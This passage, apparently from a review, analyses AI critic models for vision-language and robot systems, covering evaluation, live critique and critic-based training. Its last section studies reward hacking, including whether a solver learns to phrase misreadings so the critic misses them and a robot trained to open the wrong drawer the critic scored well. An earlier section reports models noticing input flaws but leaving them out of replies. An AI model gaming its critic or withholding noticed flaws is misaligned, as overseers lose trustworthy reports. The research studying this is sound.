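Average accuracy hardly changed with noise or style, even though individual verdicts did, because about as many became right as became wrong. When Zhang and colleagues split the results into 180 smaller comparisons, none remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. However, these tests measure net gain or loss, so they wouldn't detect changes that cancel out. Some verdicts could also have changed because of ordinary variation between runs.

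Showing the frames as separate images instead of one storyboard was a larger change. The verdict changed for 35.7 percent of the successful attempts and 25.6 percent of the failures. These changes can't be attributed to the layout alone, because the wording of the prompts and the dates of the runs also differed. Only 10 of 270 smaller comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

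### How much is poor vision to blame?

The most direct way to test whether vision is the problem is to give the judge the facts in writing. Zhang and colleagues did this in another experiment with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, supplying a list of facts from the simulator either instead of the images or alongside them. The test used 98 pairs of attempts with the same sequence of actions, where one attempt in each pair failed because of a change in the world, such as a goal in a different place. The judge had to accept the successful attempt and reject the failed one.

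| Evidence | GPT-5.4, both verdicts right | Gemini 3.1 Pro, both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 46.9% | 60.2% |
| Written facts | 76.5% | 92.9% |
| Both | 76.5% | 99.0% |

Replacing the images with written facts eliminated more than half of GPT-5.4's failures and about four-fifths of Gemini's. This is good evidence that poor vision is a major cause, and it fits VISCO's finding that critics had more trouble with perception than with reasoning. But the written facts also made it easier for GPT-5.4 to infer the goal from a successful example, which it did 90.5 percent of the time with facts and 40.5 percent with images. GPT-5.4's improvement also varied so much between environments that the more cautious of two statistical estimates doesn't rule out zero improvement. The share of failures due to vision could be quite different for charts and photographs, which may be easier or harder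 to read than small grid pictures.

Vision can't explain everything, since GPT-5.4 still failed on almost a quarter of the pairs when it had the facts in writing.

### Some judges agree too much, others too little

VISCO's critics rejected too few answers. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) found a similar tendency, which it calls agreement bias, in models that check the work of web, computer and robot agents. The bias appeared across more than 13 model families. Having the model first describe good behaviour, using only part of the information about the case, raised the detection of failures by 25 percentage points and accuracy by 14. These gains don't establish that a habit of agreeing caused the errors, because forming expectations first could also make a model less dependent on the account it is judging.

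In a larger test by Zhang and colleagues, with 432 pairs of attempts, not all judges accepted too much, which suggests that agreement is not the general cause.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2% | 63.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0% | 53.0% | 32.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.3% | 93.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

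Qwen3-32B accepted everything, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected nearly everything. Claude overlooked few failures, but only because it also rejected most successes.

The required output format can change these tendencies. On 98 pairs, Claude accepted 25.5 percent of the successes when it gave only a verdict and 69.4 percent when it gave the verdict in a structured format. It still rejected 81.6 percent of the failures, down from 93.9 percent. When GPT-5.4 had to include a structured rationale, it rejected 87.8 percent of the failures, up from 54.1 percent, but accepted only 44.9 percent of the successes, down from 82.7 percent. The number of pairs it judged correctly hardly changed, so the rationale made it reject more often without clearly making it better at telling successes from failures.

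### Noticing an error without reporting it

A model may also recognize a flaw and not mention it. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark, measures this by comparing models' reasoning with their replies. The flaws are in the user's input, not in a solver's answer. For example, one question asks about a structure in the base of the skull, but the image is a geometric diagram. Other inputs are ambiguous, contradictory or impossible to answer. The prompts don't tell the model to look for flaws.

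On average, the 14 models pointed out a flaw in only 33.2 percent of the 3,146 inputs. Li and colleagues also examined the reasoning of five models.

| Model | Flaw found in the reasoning | Flaw mentioned in the reply | Share of found flaws left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51% | 40% | 28% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 51% | 37% | 34% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 47% | 32% | 37% |
| GLM-4.6V | 42% | 16% | 63% |
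| Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision | 44% | 15% | 68% |
| Average | 47% | 28% | 46% |

The models differed much more in how often they reported flaws than in how often they noticed them. GLM-4.6V noticed almost as many as Gemini-3-Flash but mentioned half as many. More than half of the flaws didn't appear even in the models' reasoning, so failing to report them is only part of the problem. A model could also have acted on a flaw it didn't report, since a reply that corrects the input without mentioning the flaw counts as a failure to report.

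This gap may be smaller for a critic, because its task is to find errors. Khan and colleagues checked whether their Gemini judge's explanations mentioned errors that its scores didn't reflect. They found some, especially when the judge scored one answer at a time, but counting these as detections improved the results only slightly. Most of the missed errors in their study were therefore probably not ones the judge had noticed but failed to report. However, they could read only the final explanations, so the judge might have noticed more errors in its hidden reasoning.

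Unreadable output can also look like poor vision. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash describe 144 grid scenes in a structured format, but their software could read only 30. The average score was 0.17 out of 1, with unreadable descriptions counted as zero. After they fixed a problem in how the outputs were generated and handled, the software could read 143, and the average rose to 0.79.

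## Does a critic improve new answers while they are being produced?

In a fixed-set evaluation, a program compares the critic's verdict with a stored label, and the answer doesn't change. In a live evaluation, the solver reads the critique and answers again, and only the final answers are scored. The solver may be newer than the critic and make mistakes that weren't in the critic's training data. Its answers are free-form, so an error can be anywhere, and often there is none. The solver may also ignore a correct critique, or abandon a right answer because of a false one.

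### When critique lowers accuracy

Whether live critique helps depends partly on how good the solver already is. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that the solver repairs after the critique, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Out of N answers, (1 − a)N are wrong, and the solver repairs (1 − a)rN of them. The other aN are right, and it spoils adN of them. Subtracting and dividing by N gives

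change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ad.

VISCO's correction gain is r − d, which leaves out a. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers when r is 0.3 and d is 0.1, which gives a correction gain of 0.2 in every row.

| Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 120 | 60 | +6 points |
| 750 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| 900 | 30 | 90 | −6 points |
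| 980 | 6 | 98 | −9.2 points |

The break-even accuracy is r / (r + d), here 75 percent. Above it, the same critique does more harm than good.

Both rates depend on the solver as well as the critic. A critic that flags 60 percent of the wrong answers and 10 percent of the right ones would produce the rates in the table if the solver corrected half of the flagged wrong answers and made every flagged right answer wrong. If the solver instead kept half of the flagged right answers, d would fall to 0.05 and the break-even accuracy would rise to 86 percent.

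### Telling the solver what is wrong

Critic-V, which learned from absurd inserted errors, comments on a complete answer. It is prompted to identify the answer's weaknesses, which implies that there are some. The solver then answers again using the critique and the original question. This could be repeated for several rounds, but Zhang and colleagues used one critique per question in their tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the critique for three solvers, all from 2024 or earlier.

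| Benchmark | Qwen2-VL-7B | DeepSeek-VL-7B | LLaVA-v1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 61.4 → 73.2 | 35.3 → 53.1 | 37.8 → 53.1 |
| MathVerse | 25.8 → 32.9 | 18.4 → 28.9 | 26.0 → 30.5 |
| RealWorldQA | 70.1 → 74.9 | 58.1 → 62.1 | 50.7 → 63.5 |
| MMBench | 80.7 → 82.8 | 73.5 → 79.0 | 68.4 → 73.8 |
| SEEDBench | 74.7 → 76.5 | 70.2 → 70.6 | 65.6 → 70.1 |
| MMT-Bench | 60.4 → 62.0 | 46.5 → 53.6 | 36.0 → 47.4 |
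| ScienceQA | 73.4 → 74.5 | 61.7 → 67.1 | 60.8 → 65.2 |
| MMStar | 60.7 → 56.2 | 37.1 → 41.4 | 32.2 → 38.4 |

Accuracy rose in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The average gain was 3.2 points for Qwen2-VL-7B, 6.9 for DeepSeek-VL-7B and 8.1 for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The break-even rule predicts smaller gains for the strongest solver. But Critic-V is itself a fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B, so its critiques may also have contained less new information for that solver than for the two weaker ones.

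Qwen2-VL-7B gained 11.8 points on MathVista but lost 4.5 on MMStar, a benchmark of questions chosen to be unanswerable without the image. Zhang and colleagues report only the net changes, but the solver must have changed at least 7.4 percent of its right answers on MMStar to wrong ones. That minimum assumes it corrected none of its wrong answers. If it corrected a fifth of them, it also changed about a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones.

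Much of the gain on MathVista came from training the critic. When Qwen2-VL-7B critiqued its own answers without critic training, its accuracy rose only to 63.4 percent, compared with 73.2 percent using Critic-V's trained critic. With the special prompt and no critique, it reached 61.8 percent. On MMBench, a general test, accuracy was only 0.7 points higher with the trained critic than with the untrained one. Zhang and colleagues didn't run this comparison on MMStar, so it isn't clear whether the training caused the loss of accuracy there.

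### Revising or copying

If a critique contains the answer, a solver can improve without understanding its mistake. In one of Critic-V's published examples, the solver names the wrong capital of Oregon and the critic tells it that the capital is Salem. Liu and colleagues, who built MMC, object that Critic-V often reveals the answer, which makes revision close to copying. With the same critic, DeepSeek-VL-7B and LLaVA-v1.5-7B both finished at 53.1 percent on MathVista, despite different starting scores. Copying could explain this, but so could coincidence.

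MMC's critic sometimes gives answers away too, as its critique of the local maximum showed, and it can do so over several rounds. In one example, the solver must say when spending per student in Jamaica increased the most. The solver answers 2008–2009, and the critic replies that the steepest rise was between 2004 and 2005. After the solver adopts this, the critic asks for a single year, and the solver gives the expected answer, 2005.

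The results were good for all three solvers:

| Benchmark | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| M³CoT | 57.8 → 73.7 | 67.6 → 76.2 | 57.6 → 70.6 |
| ScienceQA | 80.1 → 91.7 | 81.6 → 92.1 | 88.4 → 93.3 |
| MathVista | 58.2 → 68.1 | 68.2 → 73.6 | 58.3 → 67.3 |
| MathVerse | 31.9 → 39.0 | 49.2 → 49.6 | 37.0 → 41.9 |
| MathVision | 16.3 → 22.4 | 25.1 → 27.5 | 18.4 → 23.7 |
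| ChartQA | 83.0 → 85.9 | 87.3 → 89.1 | 83.3 → 85.5 |
| MMStar | 60.7 → 60.9 | 63.9 → 64.4 | 61.5 → 62.1 |

InternVL2-8B wrote none of the critic's training answers, so the benefit isn't limited to solvers whose mistakes the critic was trained on. The gain on ScienceQA is large given the high starting accuracy. Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 80.1 to 91.7 percent, so it must have corrected at least 58 percent of its wrong answers, and more if it got any previously right ones wrong. The gain was again smallest on MMStar.

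The training questions came from the same sources as the training sets of the test benchmarks, including M³CoT, where the gains were largest. The critic may therefore have become better at answering these questions as well as at criticizing answers to them. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues compare the revised answers with answers from the trained critic alone. If the critic's answers were just as good, the exchange with the solver would add nothing.

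Liu and colleagues also compare their critic with Critic-V, but the comparison is unreliable because they list Critic-V's published scores next to their own starting scores for Qwen2-VL-7B, which differ from the ones Zhang and colleagues measured. Critic-V therefore appears to lower accuracy on ScienceQA by 5.6 points, although Zhang and colleagues found a gain of 1.1 points.

### When the critic is satisfied

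MMC's critic also estimates how likely the answer is to be right, using a small network added to the model. The solver revises only while this estimate is below a threshold. With Qwen2-VL-7B on MathVista, adding the estimate raised final accuracy from 64.8 to 68.1 percent, more than twice the gain from filtering the training critiques. Part of this gain could be a side effect of training the critic to judge correctness. Still, deciding better which answers to leave alone keeps d low.

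The table follows the same solver through four revisions.

| Revision | Answers the critic sent back | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.2% |
| First | 335 | 66.0% |
| Second | 170 | 67.5% |
| Third | 137 | 67.9% |
| Fourth | 115 | 68.1% |

Liu and colleagues take the falling number of criticisms as a sign that the feedback works, but the critic also accepts many wrong answers. If they used the standard MathVista test set of 1,000 questions, 321 answers were still wrong before the fourth revision. The critic sent back only 115 answers, so it accepted at least 206 of the wrong ones, almost two-thirds. The third and fourth revisions together produced 252 new attempts and a net gain of about six right answers. More rounds of the same critique would hardly help, because the remaining errors are mostly ones that the critic doesn't detect or the solver can't fix.

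Liu and colleagues give an example of each. In one problem, the solver picks the wrong side of a triangle as the hypotenuse. The critic identifies the right one, but the solver doesn't fix its reasoning and gets the wrong answer. In another, the solver adds up the cells on two crossing diagonals and counts the shared cell twice, and the critic misses the error.

Small solvers seem to ignore correct critiques more often. With the same critic, Qwen2-VL-2B gained 8.7 points on M³CoT and 0.5 on MathVerse, while the seven-billion-parameter version gained 15.9 and 7.1. The weaker solver had a lower r here, although by the break-even rule a less accurate solver would gain more at the same r and d.

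### Limiting what a critic can change

A false critique does the most harm when the solver relies on incorrect information in it. Some systems reduce this risk by using the critic only to choose where the solver should try again.

Min and colleagues do this with Perceval, cutting the answer off just before the first words it flags and letting the solver continue from there. In Solution A, the program would keep "January's bar stands at 20" and delete everything from February's bar onwards, including the later steps that depend on the misreading. Perceval then checks the new version, and the process repeats until Perceval finds no errors, for at most k rounds. If Perceval flags a true statement, the solver only has to reread that part of the image and will often write the same thing.

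Min and colleagues compared this with majority voting, which takes the most common of k answers from the solver. Their trained three-billion-parameter solver got 83.2 percent right on V\* with a single answer.

| k | Majority vote | Cut and continue | Cut, add a hint and continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85.3% | 88.0% | 86.9% |
| 8 | 85.9% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| 16 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 88.5% |

Voting stopped improving early, as it must when the solver's most common answer is a misreading. On BLINK, a broader test of perception, voting scored 48.4 percent with 16 answers and cutting scored 49.4. On V\* at k = 16, cutting got only seven more of the 191 questions right than voting did, though it was ahead at every k on both tests.

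These comparisons don't control for computation. Majority voting always generates k complete answers, while cutting generates at most k partial rewrites and can stop after the first check. But every round of cutting also requires Perceval to write an analysis. Min and colleagues don't report the total computation, so cutting could use more or less than majority voting.

In the last column, the program also adds a hint after the cut, such as a reminder that the mug is not on the brick. The hint didn't help. Min and colleagues suspect that the solver had seen too few examples of such reflection in training. The difference is at most two questions, so the more cautious reading is that most of the benefit came from knowing where to cut.

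### Choosing each step as the solver writes it

Another way to limit the critic is to have it choose among the solver's own suggestions. LLaVA-Critic-R1 did this with 128 finished answers. In *VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026), the solver proposes three versions of each next step and a verifier picks one before the solver continues, which is meant to keep early errors from spreading.

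VERDICT's own verifier needs no training. Three copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same model as the solver, score each proposed step from 0 to 1. One judges whether the image supports it, one whether it follows logically, and one whether it is relevant to the question. A program then moves the scores towards each other. Judge i starts with the score ŝᵢ and ends with

sᵢ = (average of the other judges' final scores + λᵢ · ŝᵢ) / (1 + λᵢ).

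A judge with a larger λ changes its score less. The value of λ is 1.5 for the visual judge, 1.0 for the logical judge and 0.8 for the relevance judge. The program accepts a step if the judges' final scores average above 0.6 and their average distance from that average is below 0.1. It then chooses the accepted step with the highest average score. If it accepts none, it chooses the step with the highest result after subtracting the average distance from its average score.

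Suppose the solver proposes "February's bar stands at 40", and the visual judge gives it 0.3 while the other two give it 0.9. The final scores are about 0.48, 0.76 and 0.74. Their average, 0.66, is high enough, but the average distance is 0.12, so the program rejects the step. A plain average of 0.7 would have hidden the disagreement. (Sinha and colleagues write that the adjustment leaves the average unchanged. With unequal values of λ it doesn't, and here it moves towards the visual judge.)

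As with OmniHallu's vote, agreement can't help when every judge shares the same misreading. This is a particular risk here because the judges and the solver are the same model. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that the method also fails when none of the three proposed steps is any good.

They ran several trained critics on the same proposed steps. The table also includes self-refinement, in which the solver revises its own answers.

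| Benchmark | No verifier | LLaVA-Critic | Critic-V | Self-refinement | Plain average of three judges | VERDICT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DSRBench | 56.1 | 52.7 | 53.3 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 59.0 |
| CV-Bench-3D | 76.4 | 81.6 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| CV-Bench-2D | 74.3 | 67.5 | 75.4 | 66.1 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| BLINK | 48.3 | 49.2 | 46.2 | 40.2 | 50.2 | 51.3 |
| MMStar | 61.3 | 64.1 | 55.8 | 55.1 | 64.1 | 65.9 |
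| AI2D | 81.5 | 81.8 | 80.2 | 73.3 | 82.2 | 83.1 |
| Average | 66.3 | 66.2 | 64.7 | 60.4 | 68.7 | 70.2 |

LLaVA-Critic lowered the solver's accuracy by 3.4 points on 3DSRBench, which asks about the height, location and orientation of objects in space, and by 6.8 points on CV-Bench-2D, which covers counting and positions in the picture. It raised accuracy by 5.2 points on CV-Bench-3D, which covers depth and distance. Training as a critic had clearly improved LLaVA-Critic on VISCO's fixed answers, but here it left the solver's average accuracy almost unchanged. The two results are compatible because LLaVA-Critic learned to grade complete answers, while this test required it to choose among unfinished ones.

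Critic-V lost 5.4 points on MMStar, close to the 4.5-point loss that Zhang and colleagues found with a different solver and a different way of using the critic. This makes it less likely that the earlier loss was due to chance.

The other losses are less certain. *A Nash Equilibrium Framework for Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the same work from May, lists lower scores for the solver without a verifier on four of the six benchmarks. On CV-Bench-2D, the solver alone scores 49.3 in the May version and 74.3 in *VERDICT*, the August version, while the score with LLaVA-Critic is 67.5 in both. LLaVA-Critic therefore appears to raise the score by about 18 points in the earlier version and lower it by about seven in the later one. On 3DSRBench, the two versions agree on the scores with and without LLaVA-Critic, so that loss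 is better supported.

VERDICT gains 3.8 points on average, but simply averaging the three judges gives more than half of that gain. The gain also depends on capable judges. With two-billion-parameter judges, VERDICT's accuracy on 3DSRBench was 0.4 points lower than with no verifier. Checking every step made answering take 3.8 times as long.

### Weak solvers, strong solvers and a critic that can't see

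*Keep the Image in Mind* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested one kind of critic with solvers of different strengths. The critic is a language model with no special training and no access to the image. It checks the Visual Board, a structured record in which the solver keeps separate lists of observations from the image, uncertainties, and inferences. The solver can also crop the image or use a visual tool to answer a neutral question about it.

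When the solver submits an answer, the critic checks whether the conclusions follow from the recorded facts. If they don't, it can ask the solver to re-examine a particular detail. The solver may then replace the faulty entry, and the process can run for up to three rounds. In one geometry problem, the solver reasoned that the answer should be an octahedron, but it had recorded option A as a tetrahedron, so it answered that none of the options fitted. The critic noticed the conflict and asked the solver to look again, and the solver corrected the entry and chose A. Zhu and colleagues call this an illustration and not a typical case, because most changes to the Board add or keep facts instead of correcting them.

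The table gives the results on 500 geometry questions. The Board and the visual tools were available both with and without the critic, and each critic was about as large as its solver.

| Solver | Correct without the critic | Correct with the critic | Tokens per question without | Tokens per question with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 36.80% | 48.80% | 44,274 | 55,825 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.80% | 58.75% | 28,374 | 50,421 |
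| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69.80% | 68.47% | 17,187 | 42,776 |

The critic helped the two small solvers a lot, but it slightly hurt the strongest one and more than doubled the amount of text that solver used. Zhu and colleagues explain that small solvers often fail to detect conflicts between their premises and their answers, and that stronger ones don't need the extra review.

The break-even rule gives a second reason why a critic with the same r and d could help the smallest solver and hurt the strongest. At the smallest solver's 36.8 percent accuracy, critique raises accuracy as long as d is less than 1.7 times r. At the strongest solver's 69.8 percent, d has to be less than 0.43 times r. The strongest solver's loss is only about seven questions out of 500 and could be chance. It also can't be attributed to the text-only critic alone, because removing the critic from the Qwen3.8-Flash system also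 switched off a final check of the recorded facts against the image.

For the smallest solver, the comparison without a critic also slightly overstates the critic's benefit. Qwen3-VL-4B got 39.4 percent right on its own, without the Board, tools or critic. The whole system scored 9.4 points higher than that, compared with a 12-point gain over the system without a critic.

The critic needed the Board as well. When Zhu and colleagues removed the Board but kept the tools and the critic, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy fell to 30.0 percent, well below what it achieved by answering directly, and the critic intervened 4,293 times instead of 1,696. With unstructured notes in place of the Board, accuracy was 35.8 percent, even though the critic could read the notes too. A text-only critic can compare a conclusion with a premise only if the solver has written the premise down clearly.

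Even then, as Zhu and colleagues admit, it can't detect a misreading that fits everything else, such as the one in Solution A.

### From recordings to a working robot

*Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training critics and tests the resulting critics on fixed recordings and in live operation. The paper is about robot manipulation, not questions about images. The two kinds of test used separate critics trained on different tasks, so the results don't show how any single critic performs in both settings.

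The critic, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, sees two images of a robot at work and chooses the one that shows more progress towards the goal. It is trained on recordings of the robot's own successes and failures. From pairs of images within a successful attempt, it learns that later images show more progress. Other pairs match an image from a success with one from a failure that began from the same position. On recordings of eight simulated kitchen tasks, the critic chose correctly 93.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.7 percent for Gemini 3 and 50 percent for guessing. On recordings of real robots, it chose correctly 90.0 percent of the time.

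In live operation, the robot's control program proposes 100 possible movements, and the system keeps five clearly different ones. A video model predicts what the scene would look like after each of the five. The critic compares the predicted images in pairs, and the robot carries out the movement whose image wins the most comparisons. The process then repeats from the new position.

| Task with a real robot | Successes in 50 attempts without the critic | With the critic |
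|---|---|---|
| Stack a cup on a block | 23 | 32 |
| Pick up a Lego brick | 11 | 16 |
| Put a Lego brick in a bowl | 6 | 8 |

The improvement averages 11 percentage points, which is useful but modest for a method that is right more than 90 percent of the time on recordings. One reason is that a critic can only choose among the movements it is offered. In an idealized test, a critic that always picked the best option raised the success rate from 31 to only 48 percent. Some predicted images are also wrong, showing the robot gripping the brick when the real robot misses it.

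Bad predictions can't be the only problem, because the average success rate rose by only 5.9 points, from 43.6 to 49.5 percent, in a separate test where a simulator gave the critic the true result of each movement. The critic helped on 12 of the 18 simulated tasks, made no difference on one and did harm on five.

Of the five tasks that the robot already completed more than 60 percent of the time, four got worse and one improved. Of the 13 harder tasks, only one got worse. The break-even rule predicts this pattern, but the kind of task may also matter, because the four easier tasks that got worse all involved picking up an object and putting it somewhere else.

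A critic trained only on successful attempts shows how a score on a fixed set of pairs can mislead. It chose correctly for 88.6 percent of the pairs from the simulated kitchen, just five points less than the full version. But its accuracy dropped by 26 percent on pairs that matched a success with a failure, the comparisons that matter most when a robot has to avoid a mistake. In the live test with the Lego brick, a critic trained this way led to 12 successes in 50 attempts, one more than with no critic, and it made no difference when the task was to put the brick in the bowl.

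## What happens when a model is trained on a critic's verdicts?

Checking every new answer with a critic takes extra time and computation. Developers can instead use the critic while training the solver, so that the solver makes fewer mistakes.

The usual reward for training a solver depends only on its final answer, and GRPO gives every word of a solution the same advantage. Solution A ends in a wrong answer, so training makes all of it less probable, including the true readings for January and April. If a solver misreads February's bar but reaches the right answer through a second mistake, training makes the misreading more probable. Over many attempts, training should still favor true readings because they lead to right answers more often, but this is a slow and noisy way to learn which claim was wrong. *PRPO* (2026) also points out that only a few words in a solution report what is in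 the image, so the many words of reasoning dominate the update.

### A penalty for the flagged words

Perceval returns the exact words that contradict the image, so a program can lower the advantage of those words alone. In the method that Min and colleagues use, A is the advantage of the whole answer, and each flagged token gets

A′ = A − α|A|.

All other tokens keep A. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.5, an advantage of 0.8 becomes 0.4, and one of −0.8 becomes −1.2. When A is positive, A − α|A| can't fall below zero, so a false claim inside a correct answer is reinforced less than the words around it but never discouraged. In the lucky solution above, the false claim "February's bar stands at 40" would still become more likely.

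Min and colleagues use α = 0.1, which changes 0.8 only to 0.72 and −0.8 to −0.88. The rule has no effect when every attempt at a question succeeds or every attempt fails, because A is then zero. If the solver misreads February's bar every time and always answers wrongly, it learns nothing from Perceval's verdicts, even if Perceval catches every misreading. A critic could add the most on these questions, since the solver learns nothing from the final answer either.

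Subtracting an amount that doesn't depend on A would avoid both problems. *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026) does this with a penalty of up to 0.5, so a suspect token in a correct answer could go from 0.3 to −0.2. It finds suspect tokens with a statistical test instead of a critic. But a false alarm can then turn a reward for a true statement into a punishment, whereas under Perceval's rule it only makes the reward smaller.

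### Gains over plain GRPO

The table shows how accuracy changed when Min and colleagues added Perceval's penalty to GRPO, for solvers with three and seven billion parameters.

| Task group | Benchmark | 3B solver | 7B solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual search | V\* | 80.1 → 83.2 | 84.3 → 86.4 |
| Perception | BLINK | 49.1 → 48.8 | 53.6 → 54.5 |
| Perception | MMStar | 55.3 → 55.8 | 62.0 → 63.8 |
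| Perception | MME-RealWorld-Lite | 46.8 → 47.6 | 49.5 → 50.0 |
| Perception | RealWorldQA | 62.1 → 64.9 | 66.4 → 67.4 |
| Mathematics and charts | MathVision | 23.4 → 26.3 | 28.0 → 30.9 |
| Mathematics and charts | MathVista | 65.1 → 65.6 | 71.7 → 72.0 |
| Mathematics and charts | ChartQA | 83.3 → 86.5 | 85.2 → 84.4 |

The gains were two to three points on visual search and averaged about one point on perception. On mathematics and charts, they averaged 2.2 points for the small solver and 0.8 for the larger one. Plain GRPO had already produced most of the improvement on visual search, raising the small solver from 60.7 to 80.1 percent. Perceval added six correct answers out of 191 there for the small solver and four for the larger one.

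The improvement in mathematics is the more interesting result because Min and colleagues applied Perceval's penalty only to training questions about perception and used plain GRPO for the rest. They attribute the transfer to the need to read diagrams and charts accurately before reasoning about them. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The MathVision scores fit a test of 304 problems, in which case each three-point gain is nine problems. The small solver also improved only at the chosen penalty, α = 0.1, where it scored 26.3. It scored 23.4 without a penalty, 22.7 with α = 0.03 and 22.0 with α = 0.3. The paper reports the small solver's ChartQA score as 86.5 in one place and 85.0 in another, so that gain may be closer to two points than three.

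### Rewarding consistency in a driving model

Perceval's verdicts only adjust a reward that comes from the final answer. In other systems, the critic's verdict is itself a reward. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model with a critic called Pinocchio, which checks whether the model's observations, reasoning and actions agree. The driving model takes a camera image and writes a description of the scene, a justification for its next move, and a decision, such as yielding and staying in the lane. It then plans the car's path for the next six seconds.

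This work was motivated by an existing driving model, Alpamayo. A comparison of Alpamayo's written reasoning before and after reinforcement learning, across 200 cases, found that its planned paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

Pinocchio is a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B. Its training data mix natural and inserted errors, with 10,000 records from each of four sources: annotations of expert driving, the driving model's own output, records with one part swapped in from another record, and records in which Gemini had inserted an inconsistency. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled all the records. On a sample of 100, its labels matched the majority view of four human annotators in 87 to 95 percent of cases, depending on which link between two parts of the output was being judged.

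The reward subtracts the average distance between the planned path and the expert's path. It adds a reward for correct format and the logarithms of the probabilities Pinocchio assigns to each of five links being consistent. If every link has a probability of 0.9, the logarithms add up to −0.53. If one link drops to 0.1, they add up to −2.72. With equal weights, that drop lowers the reward as much as an extra 2.2 metres of average distance from the expert's path.

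The table shows Pinocchio's accuracy on each link (averaged over consistent and inconsistent cases) and the percentage of outputs that passed after three kinds of training. The test used about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, while the training scenes came from the United States.

| Link | Pinocchio's accuracy | Trained on the path only | Trained with a judge that compares the reasoning with an expert's | Trained with Pinocchio |
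|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and description | 81 | 51.7 | 76.9 | 69.2 |
| Description and justification | 78 | 72.7 | 89.9 | 86.4 |
| Justification and decision | 94 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| Decision and path | 88 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 82.5 |
| Justification and path | 90 | 59.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
| Overall | 87 | 43.4 | 57.5 | 61.4 |

Training on Pinocchio's verdicts gave the most consistent outputs overall and raised the average path error only from 4.17 metres, with training on the path alone, to 4.32. Pinocchio did worse than the other judge on the first two links, where it is least accurate. Foutter and colleagues infer that a critic's weaknesses pass directly into the model it trains. The other judge may also have done better because it had an expert's reasoning to compare with, which would help most with describing the scene.

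Gemini also judged which outputs passed this test, so a driving model that had learned Gemini's preferences through Pinocchio would score well partly for that reason. Outputs can also be consistent but wrong. Only the first of the five links, as defined, compares the text with the image, so a model that overlooks a fallen cyclist, describes a clear road and drives on would pass the other four.

Foutter and colleagues tested this kind of situation by using Gemini to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio produced both appropriate reasoning and an appropriate path in 7.6 percent of them (about five scenes), compared with 4.6 percent (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. The improvement, which they describe as 1.6-fold, is a difference of about two scenes.

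### Satisfying the critic and not the image

Training on a critic's verdicts makes a model more likely to produce whatever the critic rewards, including mistakes the critic fails to detect. The model can therefore learn to score higher without reading the image any better. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot task in which the reward predicted by a VLM rose during training although the robot never completed the task.

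To check whether the solver was learning to deceive Perceval, Min and colleagues plotted the share of answers that Perceval flagged during training. The share fell and then levelled off. They argue that deception would have made it keep falling. But the curve contains only Perceval's verdicts, and it would also level off if the solver had already learned to phrase its misreadings in ways that Perceval misses. A better reason for optimism is that the solver gains little by deceiving Perceval. At α = 0.1, avoiding a flag changes a token's advantage by at most a tenth, and the solver still needs the right final answer.

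Rising accuracy on an independent test is reassuring but doesn't rule the problem out. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from images of an attempt. A simulator recorded what actually happened.

| Outcome | Robometer's average score before training | Share before training | After training on Robometer's score | After training on the simulator's record |
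|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the middle drawer | 0.64 | 17.2% | 27.4% | 31.1% |
| Opens the wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14.1% | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Fails in another way | 0.18 | 68.7% | 47.6% | 53.2% |

The robot succeeded more often after training on Robometer's score, but it also opened the wrong drawer more often. On a physical robot, this happened in 24.2 percent of attempts, up from 8.3 percent. After training on the simulator's record instead, the rate was 10.0 percent.

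Beforehand, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time, but most failures were easy to recognize because the robot had achieved very little. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 percent of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a simple rule. As long as training changes the model only a little, an outcome becomes more frequent if

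average score of the outcome − average score of the attempts it competes with > 0.

The average score over all attempts was 0.32, so opening the wrong drawer had an advantage of 0.29, almost as large as the advantage of 0.32 for opening the right one. A mistake can become more common even if it scores lower than a success, as long as it scores higher than the average attempt. For the umbrella question, a critic that gave Solution A a fairly good score would encourage Solution A's misreading if most other attempts were obvious nonsense.

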